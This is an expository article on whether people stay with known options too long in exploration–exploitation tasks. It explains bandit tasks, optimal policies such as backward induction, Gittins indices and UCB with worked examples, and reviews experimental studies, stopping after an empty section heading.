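# Overexploitation in exploration–exploitation dilemmas: do people stay with known options too long?

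## What does it mean to exploit too much?

The exploration–exploitation dilemma arises when someone chooses repeatedly among options of uncertain worth. Exploitation is choosing the best option known so far, and exploration is trying another that might prove better. Exploring often means accepting a lower expected reward now, but it may lead to better choices later because the result can guide them. A person overexploits, or underexplores, when they choose a known option even though the best plan over all the remaining choices would be to try another for its information. Some writers call a lasting tendency to overexploit "exploitation bias".

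Choosing where to eat is the usual illustration. The review *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* describes someone who has moved to a new city, found a favourite restaurant, and must decide whether to keep looking. As an invented example, suppose a visitor has ten dinners left in a town. The familiar restaurant gives 6 points of enjoyment each time. A new one is equally likely to give 8 points on every visit or 3 points on every visit, and the visitor can tell which after one meal.

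The new restaurant's expected worth is 5.5 and the familiar one's is 6, so a visitor with only one dinner left should choose the familiar place. With ten dinners left, it is better to try the new place first. Ten dinners at the familiar place give 60 points. Starting with the new place gives 80 if it turns out good and 57 if it turns out bad (one dinner at 3, then nine at 6), which averages 68.5. Whether returning to the familiar place is a mistake therefore depends on how many dinners remain and how good new restaurants tend to be.

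### The bandit task

Real meals at a restaurant vary from one visit to the next, so one bad dinner does not prove the restaurant is bad. Experimenters build that uncertainty into the bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes a simple version in which a person repeatedly chooses among several machines, or arms. Each arm has its own probability of paying 1 and otherwise pays 0. The person does not know the probabilities at the start and tries to earn as much as possible. In other versions, each arm pays a number of points that varies around an average.

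The person sees only the payoff of the arm they just chose, so if they underestimate an arm, they can't correct the mistake until they try that arm again.

The horizon is the number of choices left, known or expected. *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit* (Hudja and Woods, 2025) used both kinds. Some participants played games of exactly 25 rounds, while others played games with a 96% chance of continuing after each round, which gives 25 rounds on average. In each round, a participant drew a ticket from one of two or three boxes, and a red ticket paid 50 cents. The experimenters also told participants that each box held 1,000 tickets and that every number of red tickets from 0 to 1,000 was equally likely. This information is important for judging people's choices because, without it, two participants could reasonably start from different beliefs about how good an untried box might be, and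 no single policy would be optimal for both.

Those boxes were stationary: the chance of a red ticket stayed the same throughout a game. In a restless bandit, payoffs change over time whether or not anyone chooses the arm. Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006), in *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans*, had 14 people choose among four slot machines whose average payoffs drifted independently from trial to trial. What people learned about a machine went out of date, so they had reason to keep checking the others. A restless task is arguably closer to life than a stationary one, but it is harder to judge how well people choose in it. Daw and colleagues describe the optimal solution to their task as computationally intractable.

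### Greedy choice, directed exploration and random exploration

A greedy, or myopic, choice takes the option with the highest expected immediate payoff and gives no weight to information. People can depart from it in two ways. In directed exploration, they choose an option because they know less about it. In random exploration, their choices vary randomly, regardless of how uncertain the options are. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* explains random exploration as noise added to each option's value, so that a lower-value option sometimes has the higher total.

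Daw and colleagues compared three rules that show the difference between random and directed exploration. Under the first, a person usually picks the arm that seems best (the greedy choice) and occasionally picks one at random. Under the second, called softmax, the chance of choosing an arm rises with its value relative to the others, so a person picks slightly worse arms more often than much worse ones. Exploration is random under both of these rules. The third rule directs exploration by adding a bonus to arms whose payoffs are uncertain.

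A single choice isn't enough to tell the two kinds of exploration apart, because someone who takes the less-known arm may have wanted the information or may simply have been inconsistent. In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) also explain that people sample good arms more often, so the arm they value most tends to become the arm they know best. When that happens, a preference for known arms leads to the same choices as a preference for good arms.

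The Horizon task, one of three bandit tasks that Witte and colleagues used, gets round this with four instructed choices at the start of each game. These fix how much the person knows about each of two arms before any free choice. The person then has either one free choice or six. Information has a later use only in the games with six, so a person who takes the less-known arm more often in those games is exploring in the directed sense. If the first free choice also follows the difference in value less closely when six remain, that is evidence of random exploration. (Witte and colleagues call this second effect value-guided exploration, and keep "random exploration" for variability that grows with total uncertainty about the arms.)

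### Value estimates and the softmax rule

Most studies of bandit behaviour describe learning and choice with two short formulas. The first updates the value of the arm just chosen:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the person's current estimate of the arm's reward, r is the reward just received, and the arrow means the right-hand side replaces the old Q. The term in brackets, r − Q, is the prediction error. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error added to the estimate. If an arm has an estimate of 0.6 and gives no reward, the prediction error is −0.6, and a learning rate of 0.3 lowers the estimate by 0.18 to 0.42. With α at 0 the estimate never changes, and with α at 1 it always equals the latest reward. In the standard version, the estimates for unchosen arms do not change.

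The second formula is the softmax choice rule, which converts the estimates into probabilities of choice:

P(k) = exp(βQₖ) / Σᵢ exp(βQᵢ)

P(k) is the probability of choosing arm k, and Qₖ is that arm's estimated value. The exponential function, exp, makes every term positive. The sum in the denominator runs over all the arms, so the probabilities add up to 1. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly choices follow differences in estimated value. At β = 0 every arm is equally likely, and as β grows without limit the choice becomes greedy.

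With two arms, A and B, the rule reduces to a form that *A new model of decision processing in instrumental learning tasks* also gives:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_A − Q_B)))

The probability of choosing A depends only on β times the difference between the two estimates. If A's estimate is 0.2 higher than B's, a person chooses A 55% of the time when β = 1, 73% when β = 5, and 98% when β = 20.

Researchers often read β as the balance between exploring and exploiting. *Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks* argues that the parameter controls only noise in choice, so poor learning can look like exploration. This objection is sound because the softmax rule above has no term for how well a person knows an arm or for which arm they chose last. If either affects their choices, a researcher who fits the two formulas will attribute its effect to α and β and misread both.

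### Exploiting, repeating and overexploiting

The evidence is hard to interpret without distinguishing between exploiting, repeating and overexploiting. A person exploits by choosing the option they value most, repeats by choosing the same option as last time, and overexploits by exploiting when the optimal policy would explore. The optimal policy here is the rule that maximises expected total reward, given a stated prior (what the person can assume about the options at the outset), horizon and reward process.

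Suppose someone with a learning rate of 0.3 estimates the value of arm A at 0.6 and arm B at 0.5, then chooses A three times in a row and receives nothing each time. The first choice is greedy because A has the higher estimate. The first failure lowers A's estimate to 0.42, below B's, and the second lowers it to 0.29. The second and third choices therefore repeat an option that the person no longer values most, so something other than value is keeping the person on A. These two choices are not exploitation, though an observer who counts switches would find none and might conclude that the person exploits heavily. They are also not overexploitation in the strict sense, since even someone with no interest in information would have switched to B after the first failure.

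Exploitation can also be mistaken for exploration. If the person had switched to B after the first failure, that would have been a greedy choice, not an attempt to explore.

Staying with the same option most of the time can also be the best strategy. Hudja and Woods calculated that, in the two-armed game of uncertain length, a player who follows the optimal policy switches arms in only 11% of rounds, and never straight after a success.

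A definition based on the option "valued most" must also specify whose estimates of value it uses. Daw and colleagues took values from a learning model fitted to their participants' choices. Hudja and Woods took them from Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a belief on evidence, which makes an arm's expected payoff in their task (successes + 1) / (draws + 2). The two approaches can lead to different classifications of the same choice. Suppose arm A has given two successes and then two failures, while arm B has given a single failure. By Bayes' rule, A is worth 0.50 and B 0.33. A person who starts both estimates at 0.5 and learns at a rate of 0.5 ends with 0.22 for A and 0.25 for B, because the update formula gives more weight to recent payoffs. If this person picks B, the choice is greedy by the person's own estimates but exploratory by the Bayesian ones.

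### What the measures can show

The share of non-greedy choices is the most direct measure of departures from exploitation. Daw and colleagues classified 2,646 of their participants' choices as exploitative and 1,515 as exploratory, so about 36% were non-greedy. This share depends on which estimates the researcher uses, and it combines choices that result from curiosity, noise, habit and faulty learning. To judge whether people make too many or too few non-greedy choices, researchers must also compare the share with the optimal one. In Hudja and Woods's two-armed game of uncertain length, people made non-greedy choices in 18% of the rounds where expected payoffs differed, compared with 3% for the optimal policy.

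A cruder, related measure counts every choice of the arm that actually pays less as exploration. *Reviewing explore/exploit decision-making as a transdiagnostic target for psychosis, depression, and anxiety* lists it among the standard ways to quantify exploration. Someone who has early luck with the worse arm and never tries the other again is clearly overexploiting, but the measure counts every one of those choices as exploration.

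The switching rate is the proportion of choices that differ from the one before. Measuring it requires no model and no assumption about what people believe. It is also fairly stable. When Witte and colleagues tested the same people six weeks apart, its reliability was between 0.56 and 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect, better than that of any exploration parameter from their models. But it does not show why people switch or stay. In Hudja and Woods's two-armed game, people switched in 12% of rounds, close to the optimal 11%, but made six times the optimal share of non-greedy choices. Since non-greedy choices were more common than switches, people probably made many of them by staying on an arm that no longer looked best. A high switching rate is just as ambiguous. In *Beyond reward learning deficits*, people with early psychosis switched unusually often in a three-armed restless bandit because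 they left good arms too soon, although they settled on a rewarding arm, once they had found one, as readily as the comparison group did.

A cleaner test of interest in information uses only choices where two arms have the same expected payoff but the person knows less about one of them. Hudja and Woods give the example of an arm with one success and one failure beside an arm with three of each, both with an expected payoff of one half. One more success would raise the first estimate to 0.60 but the second only to 0.56, so a draw from the first arm is more informative. The optimal policy is to choose that arm in every round except the last of a game of known length, when information has no further use. People chose the less-known arm less than 20% of the time when it was not the one they had chosen last. This is the most direct sign of underexploration among these measures, but in a two-armed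 game the alternative is to repeat the last choice, so a habit of repetition would lower the figure even in someone who valued information correctly.

The reward someone loses relative to the optimal policy shows how much a mistake matters. The visitor with ten dinners, for example, loses 8.5 points on average by never trying the new restaurant. The benchmark should be the optimal policy rather than someone who knew the best arm from the start, because no learner can match that person. In Hudja and Woods's two-armed game, even the optimal policy picks the truly better arm in only 82% of rounds, while people picked it in 73%. However, lost reward alone doesn't show whether someone exploited too much, because switching between arms too often also loses reward.

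Different measures of exploration agree poorly with one another, even when each is stable over time. Anvari, Billinger and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*, gave 678 people five behavioural tasks and four questionnaires, from which they drew eleven measures of exploration. Most of the behavioural measures were too weakly related to one another, or to the questionnaires, to be treated as measures of a single tendency. Yet when 254 of the participants returned a month later, their scores on each measure were similar to their earlier ones; for switching in the bandit task, the correlation was 0.51. Witte and colleagues found much the same among bandit tasks alone, where scores for directed exploration in the Horizon task correlated at only 0.12 and 0.17 with those from the other two tasks. Someone who explores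 too little in one task may well explore enough, or too much, in another.

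## How much would an optimal decision-maker explore?

An optimal decision-maker explores when the information gained is worth more than the immediate reward given up. The value of information is the extra reward the decision-maker can expect from later choices by using it. Information that could not change any later choice has no value in this sense.

For the visitor with ten dinners left, trying the new restaurant loses half a point on average, and the information is worth 9 points. This is easy to calculate because one meal shows how good the new restaurant is. In a bandit task, a single draw only shifts the person's belief, so the optimal policy has to account for every sequence of results that might follow.

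### Updating beliefs and working backwards

Take an arm that pays 1 with a fixed but unknown probability p, and otherwise pays 0. This is a Bernoulli arm. A uniform prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After a success, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each value of p by p, and after a failure it multiplies the weight by 1 − p. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. After s successes and f failures, the weight on p is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ, which is a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1. Its mean is the Bayesian expected payoff from earlier:

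m(s, f) = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

This is also the chance that the next draw succeeds. It starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 after one success and to 3/4 after two, and falls to 1/3 after one failure. One success and one failure, in either order, bring it back to 1/2.

Backward induction finds the optimal policy by starting from the end. With one choice left, information has no use and the greedy choice is best. Knowing what the last choice is worth after every possible record, a person can work out the best choice with two left, then with three, and so on. Suppose the alternative is an arm known to pay 1 with probability 0.6. Let Vₙ(s, f) be the highest expected total with n choices left, and let V₀ = 0. Then

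Vₙ(s, f) = max{ 0.6 + Vₙ₋₁(s, f), m(1 + Vₙ₋₁(s + 1, f)) + (1 − m)Vₙ₋₁(s, f + 1) }

where m stands for m(s, f). The expression that begins with 0.6 is the total from choosing the known arm now, and the other is the total from choosing the unknown arm. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, traces the method to Richard Bellman, who applied it in 1956 to a bandit with one known arm.

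A known arm simplifies the problem. Yu (2011), in *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions*, explains that once the known arm is the optimal choice, it remains so until the end. Choosing it reveals nothing and leaves fewer choices in which to use any information, so a person never gains by putting off trying an unknown arm. Whenever the known arm is the right choice, it is therefore worth 0.6 times the number of choices left.

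### Three choices left, and four

With three choices left, staying with the known arm gives 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Suppose the person tries the unknown arm instead and it pays. Its expected payoff is now 2/3, and two choices remain. If the person draws from it again and it pays, they choose it for the last draw at 3/4, and if it fails they return to the known arm:

2/3 × (1 + 0.75) + 1/3 × 0.6 = 1.367

This beats the 1.2 available from the known arm. If the unknown arm fails on its first trial, its expected payoff drops to 1/3, and drawing from it again would bring only 1/3 × (1 + 0.6) + 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.933. The person should go back to the known arm and collect 1.2. The two outcomes are equally likely, so trying the unknown arm first is worth

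0.5 × (1 + 1.367) + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.783

which is slightly less than 1.8. The person should stay.

With four choices left, staying gives 2.4. If the first trial succeeds, three choices remain. A second success would make the last two choices worth 0.75 × (1 + 0.8) + 0.25 × 0.6 = 1.5. A failure at that point would return the unknown arm to 1/2, and the person would take 1.2 from the known arm. The three choices after a first success are therefore worth

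2/3 × (1 + 1.5) + 1/3 × 1.2 = 2.067

compared with 1.8 from the known arm. After a first failure, one more draw from the unknown arm would bring the total for the three choices to 1.533, so the person returns to the known arm for 1.8. The whole plan is worth

0.5 × (1 + 2.067) + 0.5 × 1.8 = 2.433

which is more than 2.4. The person should try the unknown arm and abandon it at the first failure, unless that failure comes on the third draw, when the two arms are tied for the last choice.

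The cost of the first trial is the same at every horizon: 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Only the value of information changes.

| Choices left | Value of information | Total if the unknown arm comes first | Total from the known arm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.033 | 1.133 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 1.783 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.133 | 2.433 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.187 | 3.087 | 3.0 |

A greedy chooser compares the unknown arm's expected reward of 0.5 with the known arm's 0.6 and takes the known arm, however many choices remain. Since they never try the unknown arm, they never learn whether it is better. As the horizon grows, the optimal policy's average reward per choice approaches 0.68, the expected reward of the better arm under the uniform prior, while the greedy chooser's stays at 0.6.

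The result can also be expressed as a break-even value, which is how often the known arm must pay before the unknown one is no longer worth trying. This value is 0.5 with one choice left, 0.591 with three and 0.616 with four. For longer horizons, *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) gives 0.81 with 40 choices left and 0.86 with 80. Someone with 40 choices left should therefore try a completely unknown arm even when they already have one that pays 80% of the time, because the unknown arm could be better still and a few failures are enough to send them back.

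### Open-ended problems and the Gittins index

When both arms are unknown, backward induction must track the successes and failures on each. A modern computer can still do this for long games. Jacko, for example, solved two-armed problems of up to 4,440 choices. Adding arms is a bigger obstacle than lengthening the game. By the formula of Villar and colleagues, three arms and a cut-off of 100 choices require about 1.1 billion separate evaluations.

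John Gittins and David Jones found a much shorter route in 1974 for problems with no fixed end, in which a reward t choices ahead counts for δᵗ of its face value. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. It can represent impatience, or the chance that the game continues, as with the 96% chance in Hudja and Woods's games of uncertain length. The Gittins index of an arm is

G = sup over τ of E[Σ δᵗrₜ] / E[Σ δᵗ]

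where both sums run from t = 0 to τ − 1, rₜ is the reward from draw t, and E means the expected value. The symbol τ stands for a stopping rule, such as "draw until the first failure", which may use only the results seen so far. The ratio is the expected reward per draw, with later draws discounted, and "sup" picks the highest ratio that any stopping rule can achieve.

An unknown arm's index is higher than its expected payoff because a person can continue after good results and stop after bad ones. Suppose there is no discounting, and someone draws once from an arm with a uniform prior, then draws again only if the first draw succeeds. They expect 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 0.833 successes from an average of 1.5 draws, or 0.556 per draw, compared with 0.5 for a single draw. Villar and colleagues put the index at 0.870 with δ = 0.99 and the best stopping rule.

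Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain the index as a comparison between an uncertain option and an equivalent sure one. In the interview *Celebrating 70* (2012), the statistician Don Berry similarly describes it as the known arm that would leave a person indifferent between it and the arm in question. This splits a problem with many arms into separate comparisons, each between one arm and a known arm. The index theorem shows that choosing the arm with the highest index is optimal. With the same cut-off of 100 choices, this method reduces the work to about 4,850 calculations, however many arms there are.

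A person can score each arm separately because drawing from one arm neither changes the others nor gives any information about them. Constant discounting also matters because it means a delay shrinks all of an arm's future rewards by the same factor, so the arm's value relative to a sure payoff does not change while the person draws from other arms.

The theorem no longer applies when these conditions fail:

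- **Switching costs.** If changing arms costs something, an arm is worth more when the person is already on it. Its score then depends on the previous choice as well as on its own record.
- **Restless arms.** If payoffs drift while nobody is choosing an arm, the arm does not stay as it was. Peter Whittle proposed a related index for such problems in 1988, but Villar and colleagues note that it does not always exist and that following it is not always optimal.
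- **Correlated arms.** If a good result from one arm also raises the expected payoff of another, the person cannot assess either in isolation.

A fixed horizon also complicates the problem. Each choice reduces the number of choices left for every arm, including those the person did not choose, which makes the problem mathematically restless even though the payoffs are stable. Whittle's index is then a good approximation when several arms are unknown, and it is exact when the only alternative is a known arm. The break-even values given earlier for 40 and 80 choices are examples of this index.

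### What optimal behaviour looks like

In standard Bernoulli bandits, the optimal policy never leaves an arm immediately after a success. Berry proved this in 1972 for games with a fixed number of choices, and Yu later extended it to many other kinds of payoff, where the optimal policy stays after a sufficiently high reward. The optimal policy does not always leave after a failure, because, as Jacko points out, a single failure is not enough reason to switch when one arm looks much better than the other.

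The example with the known arm also shows why, when two arms have equal expected payoffs, the less-known one is the better choice while later choices remain. Suppose a person with five choices left tries the unknown arm and gets two successes followed by a failure. Its expected payoff is now 3/5, the same as the known arm's, and two choices are left. Drawing from it again is worth 0.6 × (1 + 0.667) + 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.24, against 1.20 for the known arm. The extra 0.04 comes entirely from using the result of that draw to choose the better arm for the last one.

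Yu showed that this preference for the less-known arm is optimal for a broad class of bandits with constant discounting, because that arm has the higher Gittins index. Berry conjectured that the same preference is optimal for two unknown arms and a fixed number of equally important choices, and Yu described the conjecture as still open in 2011. However, researchers can check any particular game by backward induction.

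The preference for a less-known option can outweigh a lower expected payoff. Villar and colleagues compare an arm that has given one success and two failures, with an expected payoff of 0.40, to an arm that has given five of each, with an expected payoff of 0.50. With 80 choices left, the less-known arm has a slightly higher Whittle index, 0.655 against 0.638. With 40 left, the better-known arm's index is barely higher, 0.608 against 0.607, and on the final choice the indices equal the expected payoffs. A person who follows the indices would therefore explore with 80 choices left and exploit with 40 left, given the same evidence.

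Exploration also declines because the person knows more as the game goes on. In *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit*, Hudja and Woods simulate optimal play in a two-armed, 25-round game. When the arms' expected payoffs differ, the optimal player chooses the arm with the lower one in 5% of rounds from 2 to 10 and in 2% of later rounds. Switching between arms falls from 24% of rounds to 6%. The decline is similar in games with a constant chance of continuing, where the expected number of future choices never shrinks. A decline in exploration therefore doesn't by itself show that a person is planning for the end of the game.

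These percentages are low partly because the two arms usually differ a good deal, so a few draws make the better one fairly clear. They also leave out much useful exploration because they count only non-greedy choices. At the start, both arms have an expected payoff of 0.5, so either choice is greedy. If the chosen arm then fails, its expected payoff drops to 1/3, and switching to the untried arm is also greedy.

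The optimal rate of non-greedy choices is so close to zero that almost any inconsistency pushes a person above it. In a two-armed game, a random choice is non-greedy half the time when expected payoffs differ. Someone who follows the optimal policy but picks at random in one round out of ten would make non-greedy choices about 8% of the time (0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 50%). That is more than double the optimal rate, even though the extra non-greedy choices are not made to gain information. A person can therefore make many non-greedy choices and still overexploit, if those choices come when there is little to learn.

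### Approximations used as yardsticks

Because the exact optimum is often hard to compute, researchers also compare people with simpler algorithms. Many of these are index policies, which give each arm a score and choose the arm with the highest one. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) credits Gittins's work with drawing attention to index policies.

Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms add a bonus for uncertainty to an arm's average payoff. A common version is

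score = s/n + √(c ln k / n)

where s is the number of successes in n draws from the arm, k is the number of the coming choice in the game, ln is the natural logarithm, and c sets the size of the bonus. The bonus shrinks as a person draws from an arm and grows slowly while they neglect it. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes this sort of optimism about uncertain arms as an efficient approximation to the Gittins policy.

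The quality of the approximation depends heavily on c. Suppose after ten draws arm A has five successes and two failures, while arm B has one success and two failures. With c = 2, the value in the original algorithm, A scores 1.54 and B scores 1.60, so the algorithm selects B. With c = 0.18, which Jacko found to work about best in numerical experiments, A scores 0.96 and B scores 0.71, so it selects A. The Gittins indices for δ = 0.99, starting from uniform priors, are 0.82 for A and 0.67 for B. A person who chose A would therefore be underexploring by the standard of the original algorithm but choosing optimally by the Gittins index.

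Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, makes exploration random. It draws a payoff probability for each arm from the current beliefs and selects the arm with the highest draw, so the probability of selecting an arm equals the chance that the arm is best. With the arm with a uniform prior beside the arm known to pay 0.6, it tries the unknown arm 40% of the time. The standard version ignores how many choices remain, so this rate is the same with 40 choices left, when the optimal policy always tries the unknown arm, as on the last choice, when exploring is pointless.

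*A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation* (Ding, Feng and Rong, 2022) compares a family of algorithms, including a form of Thompson sampling, that differ in how fast they reduce exploration as experience accumulates. As the horizon grows without limit, Thompson sampling has the best rate of decline, while algorithms that explore for longer lose somewhat more reward and those that stop sooner do much worse. In games of limited length, however, the best rate varies by game and generally involves less exploration than Thompson sampling. Someone who explores less than Thompson sampling may therefore be closer to the best policy for the game they are playing.

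The knowledge gradient calculates each arm's value as if the next draw were the last chance to learn, after which the person would keep choosing whichever arm then looked better. In the worked example with four choices left, this gives trying the unknown arm a value of 0.5 + 3 × (0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 2.4, the same as staying. The true value is 2.433, which is higher because the person can also learn from later draws.

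The knowledge gradient shortcut fails badly when one result can't change which arm looks better. If the known arm has an expected reward of 0.7, a single success would raise the unknown arm's expected reward only to 0.667. The shortcut then gives that information no value and selects the known arm however many choices remain, even though trying the unknown arm is optimal with 40 left. *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (2016) also proves that the shortcut can switch away from an arm immediately after the best possible result, which an optimal policy for Bernoulli arms never does.

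Algorithms designed to explore do not always earn more than greedy choice. Villar and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of a clinical trial with 148 patients and two treatments, which succeeded 30% and 50% of the time.

| Rule for choosing the treatment | Average successes | Patients on the better treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 59.2 | 50.1% |
| Thompson sampling (modified) | 64.9 | 68.5% |
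| Upper confidence bound (c = 2) | 66.0 | 72.1% |
| Greedy choice | 67.8 | 78.2% |
| Gittins index | 70.2 | 86.2% |
| Whittle index | 70.7 | 87.8% |

Greedy choice beat both the upper confidence bound and Thompson sampling on average, though its results varied much more across simulations because it sometimes settled on the worse treatment. Both index policies did better than greedy choice, so some exploration helped, but the upper confidence bound and Thompson sampling explored too much for a trial of this length. Jacko, however, tested trials of 120 to 2,400 patients with several pairs of success rates and found that almost all other rules outperformed greedy ones. It is therefore risky to judge human behaviour against a convenient algorithm without checking that the algorithm does well in the task.

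### How the benchmark depends on its assumptions

Even an exactly calculated optimum depends on the assumed prior, horizon and reward process. For example, a person might have 40 choices left between an arm known to pay 0.7 and an unknown arm with an expected payoff of 0.5. Under a uniform prior, the unknown arm's break-even value is 0.81, so the person should try it. If the person instead starts with a more settled belief, equivalent to a uniform prior plus four successes and four failures, the expected payoff is still 0.5, but the break-even value falls to 0.62 and the person should stay with the known arm. An experimenter who assumed a uniform prior would wrongly count staying as overexploitation.

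Some priors remove the need to explore altogether. Suppose a person knows that one arm pays 70% of the time and the other 30%, but not which is which. A success on one arm is as informative as a failure on the other, so choosing either arm gives the same amount of information. The greedy choice is therefore always optimal, and nobody can explore too little. Jacko attributes this result to a 1956 paper by Bradt and colleagues, and Dorian Feldman generalised it in 1962 to other known pairs of payoff rates. *A Confirmation of a Conjecture on the Feldman's Two-armed Bandit Problem* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for greedy choice to be optimal at every horizon in problems of this type.

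Experimenters therefore need to tell participants how they generated the arms. Hudja and Woods point out that several earlier studies omitted or misstated this information. In one, Noah Gans and colleagues falsely told participants that each arm had already given two successes in three trials. Ding and colleagues told participants that payoffs followed fixed distributions but not how good the arms were likely to be, so participants had to supply their own prior.

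The horizon can change the optimal amount of exploration just as much. When only one choice is left, it is optimal to take the option with the highest expected reward. Jacko describes a 1981 theorem by Kelly for the case where the discount factor approaches 1, so that distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. Under certain conditions on the prior, the best arm is then the one with the fewest failures, and successes only break ties. An optimal decision-maker would therefore choose an arm with no successes and two failures over one with twenty successes and three failures. Few people would make that choice, and in a short game the second arm is the better one. If participants expect a game to end sooner than it does, their choices may be optimal for the game they expect but look like overexploitation to the experimenter.

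Stationarity matters because old results are useful only if payoffs stay much the same. If the unknown arm's chance of paying were redrawn from the same uniform distribution before every choice, a success would not help predict the next draw, and the person should take the known arm at 0.6 however many choices remained. Slower drift gives a person reason to keep checking other arms. People who wrongly believe that payoffs drift will therefore seem to explore too much, and those who wrongly believe that payoffs are fixed will settle on an arm too early.

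## Do people explore too little in bandit experiments?

Whether people seem to explore too little or too much, compared with a computed optimum, depends largely on what the experimenters measured. People usually undervalue information, but they also make more non-greedy choices than the optimal policy does.

### The early economics experiments

One of the earliest studies found evidence of both too little and too much exploration. In 1973, Abraham Horowitz had people choose between two Bernoulli arms for a fixed number of rounds. *Simple Models of Discrete Choice and Their Performance in Bandit Experiments* (Gans, Knox and Croson, 2007) reports that they revised their beliefs much as Bayes' rule requires, but chose more myopically than was optimal and also drew too often from the inferior arm. In 1995, Robert Meyer and Yong Shi found the same tendency towards myopic choice in a task that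 Hudja and Woods class as a one-armed bandit because only one option had unknown payoffs.

Hudja and Woods criticise Horowitz for not telling participants how he had generated the arms. Some choices that look myopic may therefore have been sensible given what participants believed about the arms.

Jeffrey Banks, Mark Olson and David Porter asked in 1997 whether people explore more when exploring is worthwhile. They varied the prior so that greedy choice was optimal in some games and not in others, and people's behaviour differed as predicted. But people can respond to the value of information and still explore too little. Hudja and Woods also point out that greedy choice was always optimal in the two-armed version, so nobody could have explored too little in it.

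Gans and colleagues ran a larger experiment, in which 227 students completed three two-armed games online. Each choice had a 1% chance of being the last, and the games ran to 95, 117 and 135 choices. Each success paid 10 cents. The arms' success probabilities were 0.15 and 0.40 in one game, 0.40 and 0.40 in another, and 0.40 and 0.65 in the third.

Gans and colleagues then checked which of six rules best matched each person's choices. The Gittins index fitted worst, and exponential smoothing and a "hot hand" rule fitted best. Exponential smoothing combines the learning-rate formula with greedy choice. Under the hot hand rule, a person leaves an arm only after a set number of failures in a row.

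People therefore did not follow the Gittins policy, but the result doesn't show that they explored too little. Gans and colleagues fixed the prior and discount factor in the Gittins model, while several competing models had a parameter they could adjust to each person. They say the experiment is not a sharp test of rationality.

Two other features of the study affect how much staying it could detect. The false information that each arm had succeeded in two of three earlier trials probably encouraged switching. No arm in the experiment was that good, so whichever one a person tried first was likely to disappoint. Gans and colleagues also left out 32 people because their method could not handle games with at most one switch. Their analysis of the remaining 195 therefore excludes the people who switched least, although those 32 earned about as much as everyone else.

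### Present bias and ambiguity aversion

Anderson's (2001) doctoral thesis at Caltech, *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, provides more direct evidence that people undervalue information. It reports three experiments, each testing a different family of explanations for too little exploration.

The first experiment had no search costs beyond the payoff given up by trying an option, and every option's payoffs varied equally around their average. Participants seemed to understand that information had value, but they still explored less than the optimal amount. Neither search costs nor differences in risk between options can therefore be the main cause of underexploration.

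Hudja and Woods object that Anderson drew payoffs in the thesis's four-armed task from a different distribution than the instructions implied. That weakens any comparison with an optimum for that task. The objection does not apply to the later two-armed tasks, which the University of Rhode Island's *Experimental Economics Application* describes as having Bernoulli payoffs and success rates drawn from beta distributions.

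In the second experiment, participants reported a Gittins index for each option instead of just choosing an option. The index is the sure payoff that a person would consider as good as the option. A stated index is more informative than a choice, which shows only that one option ranked above another.

Anderson used the stated indexes to test for present bias, a tendency to give the current reward extra weight over all later ones. In the earlier example with four choices left, trying the unknown arm gives up 0.1 in reward now and provides information worth 0.133 over the next three choices. A person who weights all later rewards at 70% would value that information at only 0.093 and stay with the known arm. The theory assumes that the strength of this bias is constant. In the experiment it changed over time, so Anderson concluded that present bias was not a primary explanation.

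The third experiment tested ambiguity aversion, which here means a dislike of not knowing how good an option is on average. This explanation predicts an unusual combination, in which people state indexes that are too low but pay too much to be told an arm's true average.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a person has one choice left between two arms with uniform priors, and values any arm of unknown quality at 0.1 less than its expected payoff. This person values each arm at 0.4, while someone neutral towards ambiguity values it at 0.5. Now suppose the experimenter offers to reveal the first arm's payoff probability. The neutral person would choose that arm if the probability is above 0.5, and the other arm otherwise. This plan has an expected payoff of 0.625, so the information is worth 0.125 to them. The ambiguity-averse person would choose the first arm if the probability is above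 0.4. They value this plan at 0.58, so the information is worth 0.18 to them.

Present bias, by contrast, would lower both the index and the price a person would pay now for information to use later.

Anderson (2012) measured an index and willingness to pay for information on six two-armed bandits. The indexes were significantly lower than optimal, and willingness to pay was significantly higher than optimal. The thesis reports the same pattern and finds that risk aversion and random error don't explain it. The article and the thesis appear to describe the same experiment, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

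If people avoid unknown arms because of ambiguity aversion, they are not undervaluing information itself. They would like to know what an arm pays, but they dislike having to choose it to find out.

Ambiguity aversion also mispredicts how people's errors vary. It implies that errors should change with the mean and variance of the distribution that the arms come from. In the thesis, small changes in them made no difference, and errors varied only with the horizon.

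Anderson suggests that planning shortcuts also contribute. A person who never plans more than four choices ahead would treat an unknown arm as equal to a known one that pays off with probability 0.616, however long the game. The true break-even value rises as the horizon lengthens, so the person's error would grow too, as it does in the data. But this person would also count the benefit of information over only four choices, and so would offer too little for it. This kind of shortcut therefore cannot explain both results on its own.

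### A test with only two choices

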